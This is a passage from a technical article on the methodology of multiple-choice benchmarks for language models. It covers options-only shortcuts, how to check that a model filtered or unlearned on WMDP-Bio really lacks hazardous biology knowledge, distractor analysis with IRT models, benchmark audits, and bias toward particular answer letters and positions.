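Balepur and Rudinger reject subtracting choices-only accuracy from the normal score and treating the remainder as knowledge, because a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is there. The 400 law items show how much the method matters. The last two columns give K, the score corrected for guessing, for two values of c.

| Model | With question | Options only | Difference | K with c = options-only score | K with c = 0.25 |
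|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.957 | 0.524 | 0.433 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.738 | 0.343 | 0.395 | 0.601 | 0.651 |
| Nova Pro | 0.578 | 0.255 | 0.323 | 0.434 | 0.437 |

Subtracting each model's accuracy with the question hidden from its accuracy with the question shown shrinks GPT-5.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6 from 22 percentage points to four. This method assumes that a model knows none of the answers it can pick out from the options alone, so it removes credit for items where the model also knows the answer. If a model uses clues in the options only when it doesn't know the answer, the difference is the lowest share of answers it could know. The share GPT-5.6 knows could then be anywhere from 0.433 to 0.957.

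Using the choices-only score as c is more reasonable, but it is still likely to underestimate knowledge. The correction should use the success rate on items whose answers the model does not know, while the choices-only score covers all items. A model that knows the law will recognize the key more often on items it knows, so its success rate on the others is probably lower than the choices-only score.

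The difference is still a useful measure of how much the question improves accuracy. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) measures the question's influence on a model's decision more directly, by how much the question shifts the probabilities of the options. Neither measure shows whether the model would have known the answer without clues. To find that out, the tester has to remove the clues, or keep the options and change the question so that a different option becomes correct.

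## Testing whether a model lacks hazardous biology knowledge

Cues matter just as much when a tester wants to show that a model lacks knowledge. A developer may try to keep dangerous biology out of a model and then need evidence that this worked. If the model can guess the right answers from the wording of the options, its score stays high and the safeguard looks weaker than it is. Removing the options can cause the opposite error if the new test barely detects knowledge, because even models that have the knowledge will score low.

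Researchers often test for hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous information, so researchers can publish the test without releasing the information itself. A model's score is therefore only indirect evidence about its hazardous knowledge.

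O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used the test to check whether a model stays ignorant of this material if it is left out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The unfiltered model was trained on all of the text. For the strongly filtered model, they dropped every document containing at least two of about 6,000 specialist terms, which removed 8 to 9% of documents. For a weakly filtered model, they used a classifier to restore some of these documents in the last stage of training. The models had the same design and amount of training, so a large difference in their scores most likely comes from the data.

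### Removing questions that models answer from the options

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. To find questions with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the options without the stem. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three answered 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the test. The researchers classed these as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

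Three models guessing independently at random among four options would all be right on (1/4)³ = 1.6% of the questions, or about 20. The screening models were much more accurate than that, but if their answers were independent, they would still all be right on only 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 = 14.1% of the questions, or about 179. They were all right on more than that, so they tended to succeed on the same questions. They may have used the same cues or learned the same facts from similar training data. Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Two of the three screening models also come from the same developer, Meta.

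Shared habits could make the three models agree on the key even if the options contained no cues. Each model would then be right on 25% of the questions by luck, so all three could be right together on at most 25%, which would happen if they followed the same arbitrary rule. The observed 31.8% is more than five standard errors higher, so the options must carry information about the key. Some of the 405 questions may still be lucky agreements, and the screen does not identify which.

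The table shows how the trained models did on each part of the test when they could see the stem.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

All three models did better on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones. Strong filtering lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points on the shortcut questions and by less than nine on the robust ones. After correction for guessing, the score fell from 64% to 32% on the shortcut questions and from 24% to 13% on the robust ones, roughly halving on both. If cues that require no biology, such as the length of an option, explained the models' success on the shortcut questions, filtering would have made little difference there. Many of these discarded questions must therefore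 depend on the filtered knowledge, perhaps because recognizing the correct answer among the options itself takes some familiarity with the field.

The screen therefore discarded the questions that best showed the effect of filtering. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the 405 discarded shortcut questions separate the unfiltered model from the strongly filtered one by about seven standard errors, while the 868 robust questions separate them by less than four.

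A more selective screen might keep many of the 405 biology questions. Balepur and colleagues found that the share of TruthfulQA questions with apparent shortcuts fell from 83% to 6% once they excluded those where the models had correctly inferred the hidden question. The same check would show how many of the 405 have a superficial cue.

The screen also misses some cues, because it kept every question that only one or two of the models answered correctly without the stem. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three answered correctly from each model's total shows that the screening models still chose the right answer on about 34%, 29% and 27% of the robust questions without seeing the stem. With the stem, the strongly filtered model scored only about 35%. It is much smaller than the screening models and may be worse at using cues, so the comparison does not prove that it knows nothing. Testing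 it on the options alone would show how much of its score depends on the stem.

### Scoring the answers without showing the options

O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version, which shows no options in the prompt, so the model cannot compare them. They left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options visible, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076. For each question, they scored the four answers separately, dividing each answer's log-probability by its length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

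| Model | Robust multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Fill-in | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 24% | 36.3% | 15% |
| Strongly filtered | 35.4% | 14% | 24.4% | −1% |

The robust scores differ slightly from those in the previous table because O'Brien and colleagues report two sets of figures. The correction assumes a chance level of 25% for both formats.

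The apparent effect of filtering depends on the question format. Filtering removed a little over 40% of the knowledge the test detected in the unfiltered model when the options were visible, and all of it in the fill-in version. The *Deep Ignorance* blog post from EleutherAI, one of the organizations behind the project, describes the best filters as bringing WMDP-Bio to "near-random chance". That fits the fill-in result, but the 35.4% score on the robust questions is about six standard errors above the 25% expected by chance.

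Part of the difference could come from the questions rather than the format. The screen had classed between 208 and 405 of the 1,076 fill-in questions as shortcuts, so the two versions share only some of their questions. Comparing the formats on those shared questions would separate the two effects.

The 25% chance level is also uncertain. In the fill-in version, a model without the knowledge will give the highest score to whichever answer reads most naturally after the question. Dividing each answer's score by its length does not fully remove the effect of length, because the later words of a long phrase are often easier to predict than the first. Since the longest answer is so often the key in WMDP-Bio, a model without the knowledge could score above 25%. It could score below 25% if the keys contain rarer words than the distractors. A tester can estimate the actual baseline by scoring the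 same answers after a neutral prompt with no question.

In multiple-choice versions, a model without the knowledge can also score higher if the correct answers are unevenly spread across the options. *RippleBench* (2025) describes a much larger test generated from WMDP-Bio's topics, in which the correct answer is C for 44.1% of the questions and D for only 8.1%.

### What a score near chance can prove

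A low score is evidence of ignorance only if the test can detect the knowledge in a model that has it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows how a scoring rule can fail this requirement. The study compared models trained on certain data with models retrained without it. On the ScienceQA science questions, the models trained on the data scored 0.18 higher when their choices were read from the probabilities of the answer letters. When the options were removed from the prompt and any output containing the correct letter was accepted, the gap was −0.01. A tester using that second rule would have concluded that the models had never learned the data.

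The fill-in version of WMDP-Bio passes this check, because the unfiltered model scored 12 points higher than the strongly filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues had also trained the unfiltered model until it scored above 50% on the full multiple-choice test, so there was knowledge for filtering to remove. Smaller models may be unable to reach that score. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that some existing tests, including WMDP, require capabilities that emerge only at large scale. If an unfiltered model scores at chance, the test cannot show whether filtering had any effect.

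Even so, the fill-in version misses much of what models can recognize. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% on the robust questions and 46.3% on the fill-in version, or 53% and 28% after the correction for guessing. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by nine points on the robust questions but scored almost the same on the fill-in version (36.2% against 36.3%). A model that scores at chance on the fill-in version may therefore still have knowledge that would help it recognize the right answer.

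Sampling error also limits what the score can show. With 1,076 questions, a score of 24.4% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 2.6 points. If guessing alone would score exactly 25%, the model could still know the answers to up to 2.7% of the questions, or about 29 of them. If guessing would score 20%, the best estimate is that the model knows 5.5%, or about 60 questions. An average can also obscure knowledge of a single topic. If a model knows half the answers in a topic that makes up a twentieth of the test, and nothing else, its expected score is only 1.9 points above chance, within the margin of error.

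A model can also score near chance because it is broken. This is common in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that one simple method lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 24.0% on WMDP-Bio and from 57.7% to 26.9% on MMLU, so the model could hardly answer questions on any subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) finds the same pattern with two methods and concludes that low WMDP accuracy alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

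This does not explain the Deep Ignorance result, because strong filtering lowered the MMLU score only from 44.9% to 43.2%. But MMLU covers so many subjects that it can miss damage to harmless knowledge close to the hazardous topic. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore adds expert-level "boundary" questions, which are safe but closely related to the material the model should lack. If a model fails the hazardous questions, passing the boundary questions is better evidence that its ignorance is selective than keeping its MMLU score.

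Filtering might also have removed biology quizzes from the training data and left the model unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, but the gap between them stayed close to ten points, so lack of practice with the format is unlikely to explain it.

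### Which knowledge is missing

A model that lacks only hazardous knowledge need not score 25%, because some questions may test ordinary facts. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* examines this for WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's cybersecurity part. In a sample of 128 questions, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) counts 20 that test harmless knowledge. The original model's accuracy was 58%, so a model that kept only the harmless knowledge should score about

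(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30

Lowering the score to 25% would then mean removing harmless knowledge too. Some of the filtered model's 35.4% score on the robust biology questions could also come from general biology knowledge, but experts would need to sort those questions in the same way to estimate how much.

Conversely, a filter may fit the test too well. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's list of terms from a collection of papers that includes the source papers for the WMDP-Bio questions. The filter was therefore good at removing facts on the test, but may have been worse at removing hazardous facts the test doesn't cover. Questions written from a separate set of papers would show how far the model's ignorance extends beyond the test.

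The link between the papers and the questions is weaker in cybersecurity. *SHRED* (2026) describes a search of the document collections that accompany WMDP for keywords from the correct answers. At least one keyword appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and four of the five cybersecurity matches the researchers inspected were coincidences. They conclude that a low score on WMDP-Cyber can come from real removal of knowledge or from wider damage to the model's abilities in cybersecurity.

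Researchers use different versions of WMDP-Bio. *RepSelect* (2026) uses its own selection of 189 biology questions and measures the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a different selection of 144 questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of Meta's coding model CWM, still uses all 1,273. Scores from these versions are not comparable with each other or with scores on the robust subset.

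The choice of version matters less when a model scores high. CWM had the lowest accuracy of the four models in that report, at 78.1%. Even if it answered all 405 shortcut questions correctly, it would still have scored about 68% on the other 868, so removing the shortcuts would not make it look ignorant. By contrast, the strongly filtered model appears to have kept more than half of the measured knowledge or none, depending on whether the robust or fill-in version is used.

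## Wrong options: what makes them work and which ones models choose

The distractors in a multiple-choice item determine how much a test-taker has to know to find the key. If none of them is plausible, the item is easy even when its subject is obscure. If one of them is also correct, a model that knows the answer can still lose the point. A tester can look for both problems by counting how many models choose each option. The counts also show why a model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option item doesn't always have a 25% chance of getting it right.

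### Reading a table of wrong answers

Suppose 40 models answer a four-option item. The tester ranks them by their score on the rest of the test and splits them into a strong half and a weak half.

| Option | 20 strong models | 20 weak models | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 16 | 8 | +0.40 |
| Distractor 1 | 1 | 9 | −0.40 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Distractor 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

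The discrimination index is the share of strong models that choose the key minus the share of weak models that do, here 16/20 − 8/20 = 0.40. It is a simpler counterpart to the IRT discrimination parameter a, and its value depends on how the tester forms the two groups.

Distractor 1 works as intended. Nearly half of the weak models choose it and only one strong model does, so it probably reflects a mistake that more knowledgeable models don't make. Weak and strong models choose Distractor 2 equally often, and it accounts for three of the four errors among the strong models, so the designer should check whether an expert could defend it as an answer. No model chooses Distractor 3, so the item effectively has three options and needs a new distractor. The worst sign would be a distractor that strong models choose more often than weak models do, because the answer key may then be wrong.

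Estimates from counts this small are uncertain. Even if the models' answers are independent, the index of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.14. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, cite a guideline from educational testing that each distractor should attract about 5% of test-takers, except on items that more than 90% answer correctly. With 40 models, that is two models per distractor. But a distractor that meets the guideline exactly would have a 13% chance of attracting none of the 40, so the designer should read distractor 3 before discarding it.

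The guideline that each distractor should attract at least 5% of responses is hard to apply to strong models. Three distractors can each reach 5% only if accuracy is at most 85%, and nine only if it is at most 55%. If the models answer nearly everything correctly, the tester has to add weaker models to the sample or judge the distractors by reading them.

### A curve for every option

The logistic curves used so far treat all wrong answers alike. In 1972, the American psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published the nominal response model, which gives every option its own curve. The chance that a test-taker of ability θ chooses option i is

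P_i(θ) = e^(a_i θ + g_i) / Σ_j e^(a_j θ + g_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. The slope a_i sets how the option's appeal changes with ability, and g_i sets its appeal at θ = 0. Only the differences between options matter, so the tester can set both numbers to 0 for the key.

We can fit the model to the table by placing the strong models at θ = 1 and the weak ones at θ = −1, and leaving out distractor 3. Distractor 1 then has a slope of −1.45 and distractor 2 a slope of −0.35, both with g = −1.33. At θ = 3, the key's share rises to 91%, and nearly all the remaining choices go to distractor 2. At θ = −3, distractor 1's share is 92% and the key's is less than 5%.

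The last figure is far below the 25% expected from blind guessing because the nominal response model has no guessing floor. As ability falls, the probability of choosing the option with the lowest slope approaches 1. This suits a test-taker with a firm misconception but not one who picks at random. David Thissen and Lynne Steinberg's 1984 multiple-choice model therefore adds a hidden group of test-takers who don't know the answer and guess.

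Bock's model also uses information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. In the table, weak models make three times as many errors as strong ones, so any error is moderate evidence of low ability. But weak models choose distractor 1 nine times as often as strong models, while both groups choose distractor 2 equally often, so a model that chooses distractor 1 should get a lower ability estimate than one that chooses distractor 2.

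Modeling each option separately requires two parameters for every option except the key, or six for a four-option item and 18 for a ten-option item. The 12 models in *Lost in Benchmarks?* are too few to estimate that many parameters. With small samples, a table of counts is more realistic.

### Nineteen rules and twelve benchmarks

A designer can also check items before any model answers them, using rules that educators developed for exams. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues had language models apply 19 such rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams. The rules require a clear stem, one best answer, plausible distractors, and options of similar length and grammar. They forbid "all of the above" and a correct answer that repeats words from the stem. They also forbid convergence, which is less obvious. For example, if the options are "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "green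 triangle", a test-taker can guess "red circle" because both of its parts appear in other options.

BenchMarker also searches the web for each item to check for signs of contamination, and looks for shortcuts in the options using the method described earlier. To validate it, Balepur and colleagues compared language models' judgments with 8,042 human labels. Of these, 4,123 were existing labels for writing errors in student exams. They added 3,419 labels for writing errors in AI benchmarks, 271 for shortcuts and 229 for contamination.

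The best judges agreed with people on 82% of the shortcut labels and 71% of the contamination labels. On writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 82% of the time for AI benchmarks and 86% for student exams. The student exams had so few errors that a judge that never reported one would have done better, agreeing with people 93% of the time.

Each item is checked against 19 rules, so false alarms add up. Judging from the published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged about 12% of the checks that the student exams had passed. At that rate, an item with no flaws would receive about two false flags. BenchMarker uses the best judge for each rule, which should reduce the problem, but its flaw rates are probably still too high, so comparisons between benchmarks are safer to rely on than the rates themselves.

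Balepur and colleagues then audited up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. They found 47% of TruthfulQA items online and shortcuts in 23% of items from SocialIQA, a test about social situations. The average HellaSwag item broke about eight of the 19 rules (44%). In seven benchmarks, more than 90% of the items appeared to break at least two rules, a level educators consider unacceptable. A two-rule threshold is especially vulnerable to false alarms, but the differences between sources are informative. Benchmarks taken from student exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. The exam items were also more often online, many as flashcards and other study aids.

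Ten models scored an average of 0.75 on items with at least two writing errors and 0.83 on the rest. On MMLU, they scored 0.85 on items that were online and 0.75 on the others, although the gap was much smaller on average across benchmarks. Items with shortcuts were no easier than items without them. These comparisons are between different questions, so they don't establish causes. For example, a long, complicated question is harder and also more likely to break a rule about clarity. Correcting the wording and testing the same items again would provide stronger evidence.

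When Balepur and colleagues repeated the analysis with IRT, the items with writing errors had higher difficulty and higher discrimination. Strong models may be better at working out what a confusing question means. If so, a tester who selects items by discrimination will tend to keep the badly written ones. This result is tentative because the analysis covered only ten models.

Removing the items with two or more writing errors also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.927, compared with 0.986 for random subsets of the same size. The top four models had originally scored within two percentage points of each other, so this suggests caution about small differences between models more than about large ones. Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts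 left the ranking unchanged.

### What happened when MMLU got more distractors

MMLU-Pro expands most items from four options to ten, and a language model wrote the additional distractors. The table compares MMLU-Pro with MMLU on BenchMarker's flaw rates and the average accuracy of the same ten models. The correction for guessing treats every MMLU-Pro item as having ten options.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
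|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 63% |
| Accuracy corrected for guessing | 72% | 59% |
| Items with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Items with more than one correct answer | 10% | 22% |

Accuracy fell by 16 points, or 13 after correcting for guessing, so fewer lucky guesses explain only about three points of the drop. MMLU-Pro also removed easy questions and added harder ones, which accounts for some of the rest.

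Another part of the drop may come from distractors that are correct. In one item, the question is how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change". A model that can answer the question then has to choose between two correct options. Suppose the extra 12% of items with several correct answers all have one such distractor, and models that can answer them split evenly between the two correct options. Accuracy would then fall by up to six points with no change in the models' knowledge.

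These figures do not show that machine-written distractors are worse than human ones, because MMLU-Pro has up to nine distractors per item and MMLU has only three. If every distractor in MMLU-Pro were as likely to be faulty as one in MMLU, 1 − 0.93³ = 20% of the items would have an implausible distractor and 1 − 0.90³ = 27% would have more than one correct answer. The observed rates are slightly lower. Each added distractor is still another chance for a mistake, so someone has to check all of them. The longer lists also did not stop a classifier from finding the key without seeing the question.

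Other repairs had similar side effects. In GoldenSwag, the revised subset of HellaSwag, the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with inconsistent grammar rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to correct the writing errors that BenchMarker had found in TruthfulQA. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error. A designer should therefore rerun every check after each revision.

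### Which wrong options models choose

A good distractor expresses a mistake that test-takers really make. Exam records show which mistakes are common among students. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested whether language models make the same ones. They collected 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, each with answers from at least 50 students, and compared the share of students who chose each distractor with the probability a model assigned to it.

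For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 when the models saw all the options and answered with a letter, and 0.13 to 0.18 when the researchers scored the text of each option separately. Students compare the options as they choose, which may be why the letter method matches them better.

When a model answered by letter and got the question wrong, it chose the students' most popular distractor 49 to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three. Model size made little difference to this rate. The smallest Qwen model made four times as many errors as the largest, but it chose the students' most popular distractor in 52% of them, compared with 59% for the largest. Student records are therefore a useful source of distractors for a model probe, but many distractors that mislead students will not mislead models.

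Language models may share more mistakes with each other than with students. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If most strong models choose the same "wrong" option, the tester should look up the answer, because either the models share a misconception or the key is wrong.

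Deciding how much agreement between models on wrong answers is surprising takes some care. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) tested 14 open models on matching proverbs to everyday situations. For each item, they calculated the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular distractor. This share averaged 0.65 in Arabic, 0.62 in Japanese and 0.53 in Amharic, which they compared with 0.33 for an even spread over three distractors.

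That baseline is too low, because one distractor usually gets more choices than the others by chance. If ten models choose blindly among three distractors, the most popular one receives 49% of the choices on average. This share rises to 54% with six models and 59% with four. About ten of the 14 models failed the average Amharic item, so the Amharic average of 53% is barely above chance. In Japanese, four or five models failed the average item, so 62% is only slightly above chance. The evidence is better in Arabic, where about six models failed. The Colombian result is also well above chance, since two or three models choosing blindly would give the leading distractor 63 to 67%.

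Comparing two models requires another baseline. Suppose 80% of wrong answers to an item go to one distractor and 20% to another. Two models that err independently will then choose the same distractor 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time when both are wrong, because one distractor is more attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with a baseline for the same question that excludes that pair. This separates similarity between the two models from the distractor's appeal.

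Models can also appear to share a belief when they only share a preference for an answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern other than overall skill followed the answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Testers should therefore record the text of each chosen option as well as its letter.

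Haj Ahmed and Grissom also varied how closely the distractors resembled the key. One had a related theme, one was the most similar in meaning among proverbs with other themes, and one was picked at random from an unrelated theme. In Arabic, the most similar proverb attracted 34.4% of the errors and the random one 26.9%. This gap was 16.2 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but absent for the smallest version, whose choices were close to chance. In Amharic, which most of the models handled poorly, all the distractors attracted about the same share of errors. A subtle distractor can mislead only models that understand the item well enough to detect the resemblance.

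### Distractors written by people and by models

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) directly compares distractors written by people with those written by a model. It is a benchmark of videos of young children and caregivers, and some of its questions ask how one person responds to another's action. Each of these questions has one distractor written by a person and two written by Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that can process images. Seventeen models gave 7,645 wrong answers to 896 such questions. They chose the human-written distractor in 22.1% of those answers and each generated distractor in an average of 39.0%.

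The generated distractors were therefore better at attracting errors, but some may have been chosen because they were correct, since Huynh and colleagues did not establish that every generated option was false. They found no sign that the Qwen models, which are related to the generator, avoided its distractors. The human-written option received 21.0% of the errors from Qwen models and 22.9% of those from other models.

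In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) examined the familiarity of the options, a cue that item writers may not notice. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a test-taker might choose Paris because it is the most familiar. To measure prevalence, they searched Wikipedia for the five passages closest to the combined text of the options, without using the stem. They assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and treated the option with the most passages as the most prevalent.

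On human-written science questions, always choosing the most prevalent option beat random guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When Qwen models rewrote the distractors, the advantage reached 14 points on one set but disappeared on others. With distractors from Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, it was close to zero or negative. Because the advantage depends on which model writes the distractors, a designer should measure it in the finished items. Zotos and colleagues also found that models' distractors were rarely identical to the human ones but often identical to each other, so using several generators may add less variety than a designer expects.

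Zotos and colleagues found that how often the correct answer appeared in the text they searched did not predict how many students chose it, unless the search also included the question stem. Frequency could still affect language models, which learn from that kind of text, so the researchers question whether random guessing is the right baseline for models.

### Why one divided by the number of options is a poor floor

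A guessing parameter c of 1/k, where k is the number of options, is too high when a distractor expresses a common mistake, because that distractor draws uninformed test-takers away from the key. It is too low when nobody believes one of the distractors, or when the key is more familiar than the other options.

In the invented item, the weak models' eight correct answers (40%) can mean that 10%, 20% or 33% of them know the fact, depending on c, the rate at which models without the knowledge answer correctly. With c = 0.25, the correction for guessing gives K = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. If distractor 1 is so attractive that these models succeed only 10% of the time, K is 0.33. If they never choose distractor 3 and choose evenly among the other options, c is one third and K is 0.10.

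These errors can partly cancel out over a large benchmark such as MMLU, where the average c in *Lost in Benchmarks?* was close to one quarter. They may not cancel out on a test such as TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because models that share a misconception will choose the same distractor.

A tester with enough data can estimate c for each item, using a prior centered on 1/k. If only a few models have been tested, it is more honest to calculate K for several plausible values of c and report the range.

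### Replacing distractors with city names

If distractors control an item's difficulty, removing their appeal should make almost every item easy. Song and Park tested this in August 2026 on 1,000 items each from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. They replaced the distractors with city names such as Paris, Seoul and Tokyo, then gave the items to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

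| Benchmark | Accuracy with original distractors | Accuracy with city names |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 99.1% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 98.6% |

Both versions of the MMLU questions test the same facts, but a model can score nearly 100% on the second by choosing the only option related to the topic. The original score of 60.2% therefore depends on the distractors as much as on the facts.

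Song and Park were most interested in the items that models still missed. If a model picks Seoul over the only relevant option, that option may be wrong. One MMLU item asks which factor affecting a population's growth is biotic, meaning that it involves living things. The keyed answer is "destruction of the ozone layer", which is not biotic. The correct answer, a sudden reduction in the animals' food, was among the distractors that city names had replaced, so the item had no correct option left.

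Song and Park reviewed 30 missed items and found that their method had caused 21 of the failures. Fifteen of these asked for an exception, such as which option is not part of an atom, so Paris was a valid answer. In the other six, a city happened to fit the question, such as Tokyo as a place to eat blowfish. Of the remaining nine items, three had a wrong key and three were too ambiguous to have a single answer. In another, software had turned fractions into dates, so the key to a probability question read "6-Jan" instead of 1/6.

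The method finds few of the faulty items, because a wrong key usually still looks more relevant than a city. Song and Park compared their results with MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU in which experts marked the errors. The experts had marked nine of the 373 shared items as flawed. The city names exposed two of these and flagged no sound items. When the researchers added a language model to check for unclear wording, the combined method found four of the nine but also flagged seven sound items. A miss is a good reason to check an item by hand, but a correct answer is only weak evidence that the key is right.

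Song and Park also tried to measure how strongly distractors compete, using the probabilities that a model gives to the options it doesn't choose. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i / log₂(k − 1)

H is 1 if the remaining options are equally likely and 0 if one of them has all the remaining probability. For example, if a model gives the three options it does not choose probabilities of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, their rescaled shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and H is 0.96. With probabilities of 0.098, 0.001 and 0.001, H is 0.10.

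Different models rank the items by H in almost unrelated orders. Across all pairs of six models, the average rank correlation was between −0.01 and 0.09, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that H does not describe the item itself, so Song and Park use it only to compare averages for whole benchmarks.

Part of the reason may be that H ignores how much probability is left over. A model that is 99.99% sure of its answer can have an H near 1 or near 0, depending on tiny differences in probability among options it would almost never choose. Models also differ in how they distribute the leftover probability. When Song and Park restored the fifth option to the CommonsenseQA items, the average H rose from 0.39 to 0.60 for Llama-3 8B and stayed at 0.32 for Qwen-2.5 7B. Agreement on H can be low even when models often choose the same wrong option, because H measures how evenly the leftover probability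 is spread, not which option gets the most of it. Testers still need to count the actual choices of many models to find out whether a distractor works.

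## What changes when the answer options are reordered

Counts of chosen distractors are informative only if models choose them for their content. Many models also favor a particular letter or position in the list, so they may choose a different option when the tester reorders the list, even though the question and its correct answer are the same.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the answer key to find the best and worst order for each question. GPT-4 answered 71.9% of a set of high school chemistry questions correctly in the original order. It would have scored 48.3% with the worst order for every question and 90.1% with the best. The gap between these two scores is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. Across two models and five sets of questions,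 it ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. Applying one reordering to every question would not produce such extremes, because the best order differs from question to question.

They suggested that order matters when a model gives two or three options almost equal probability and its bias toward certain positions determines which one it picks. Many of the affected questions did have options close in meaning, such as "overpriced" and "expensive".

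Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and moved every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, Llama-30B scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. With the correct answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had led by 14 points in the original order.

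They also tried to separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first place in the list. When they shuffled the letters, so that the option marked B could appear anywhere, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy across letters was 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 before. When they removed the letters, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that letter preferences are a main cause of this variation. Some open models still favored certain positions without letters, and removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so they advise against removing them as a remedy.

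### Rotating the options of one item

Ok, Park and Lee (2026) combined these two lines of work in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per item, and took the letter with the highest next-token probability as the answer. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. One of their items asks "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" The table shows its four orders and the choices of two imaginary models.

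| Order | A | B | C | D | Model that follows content | Model that always says A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) | A (heat) |
| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | B (heat) | A (electrical) |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | C (heat) | A (solar) |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | D (heat) | A (light) |

Across the four orderings, the model that follows the content uses each letter once. The other model picks the same letter every time, so it chooses four different options and is right once. A model that always answered that radiators give off light would also use each letter once, but it would be wrong every time.

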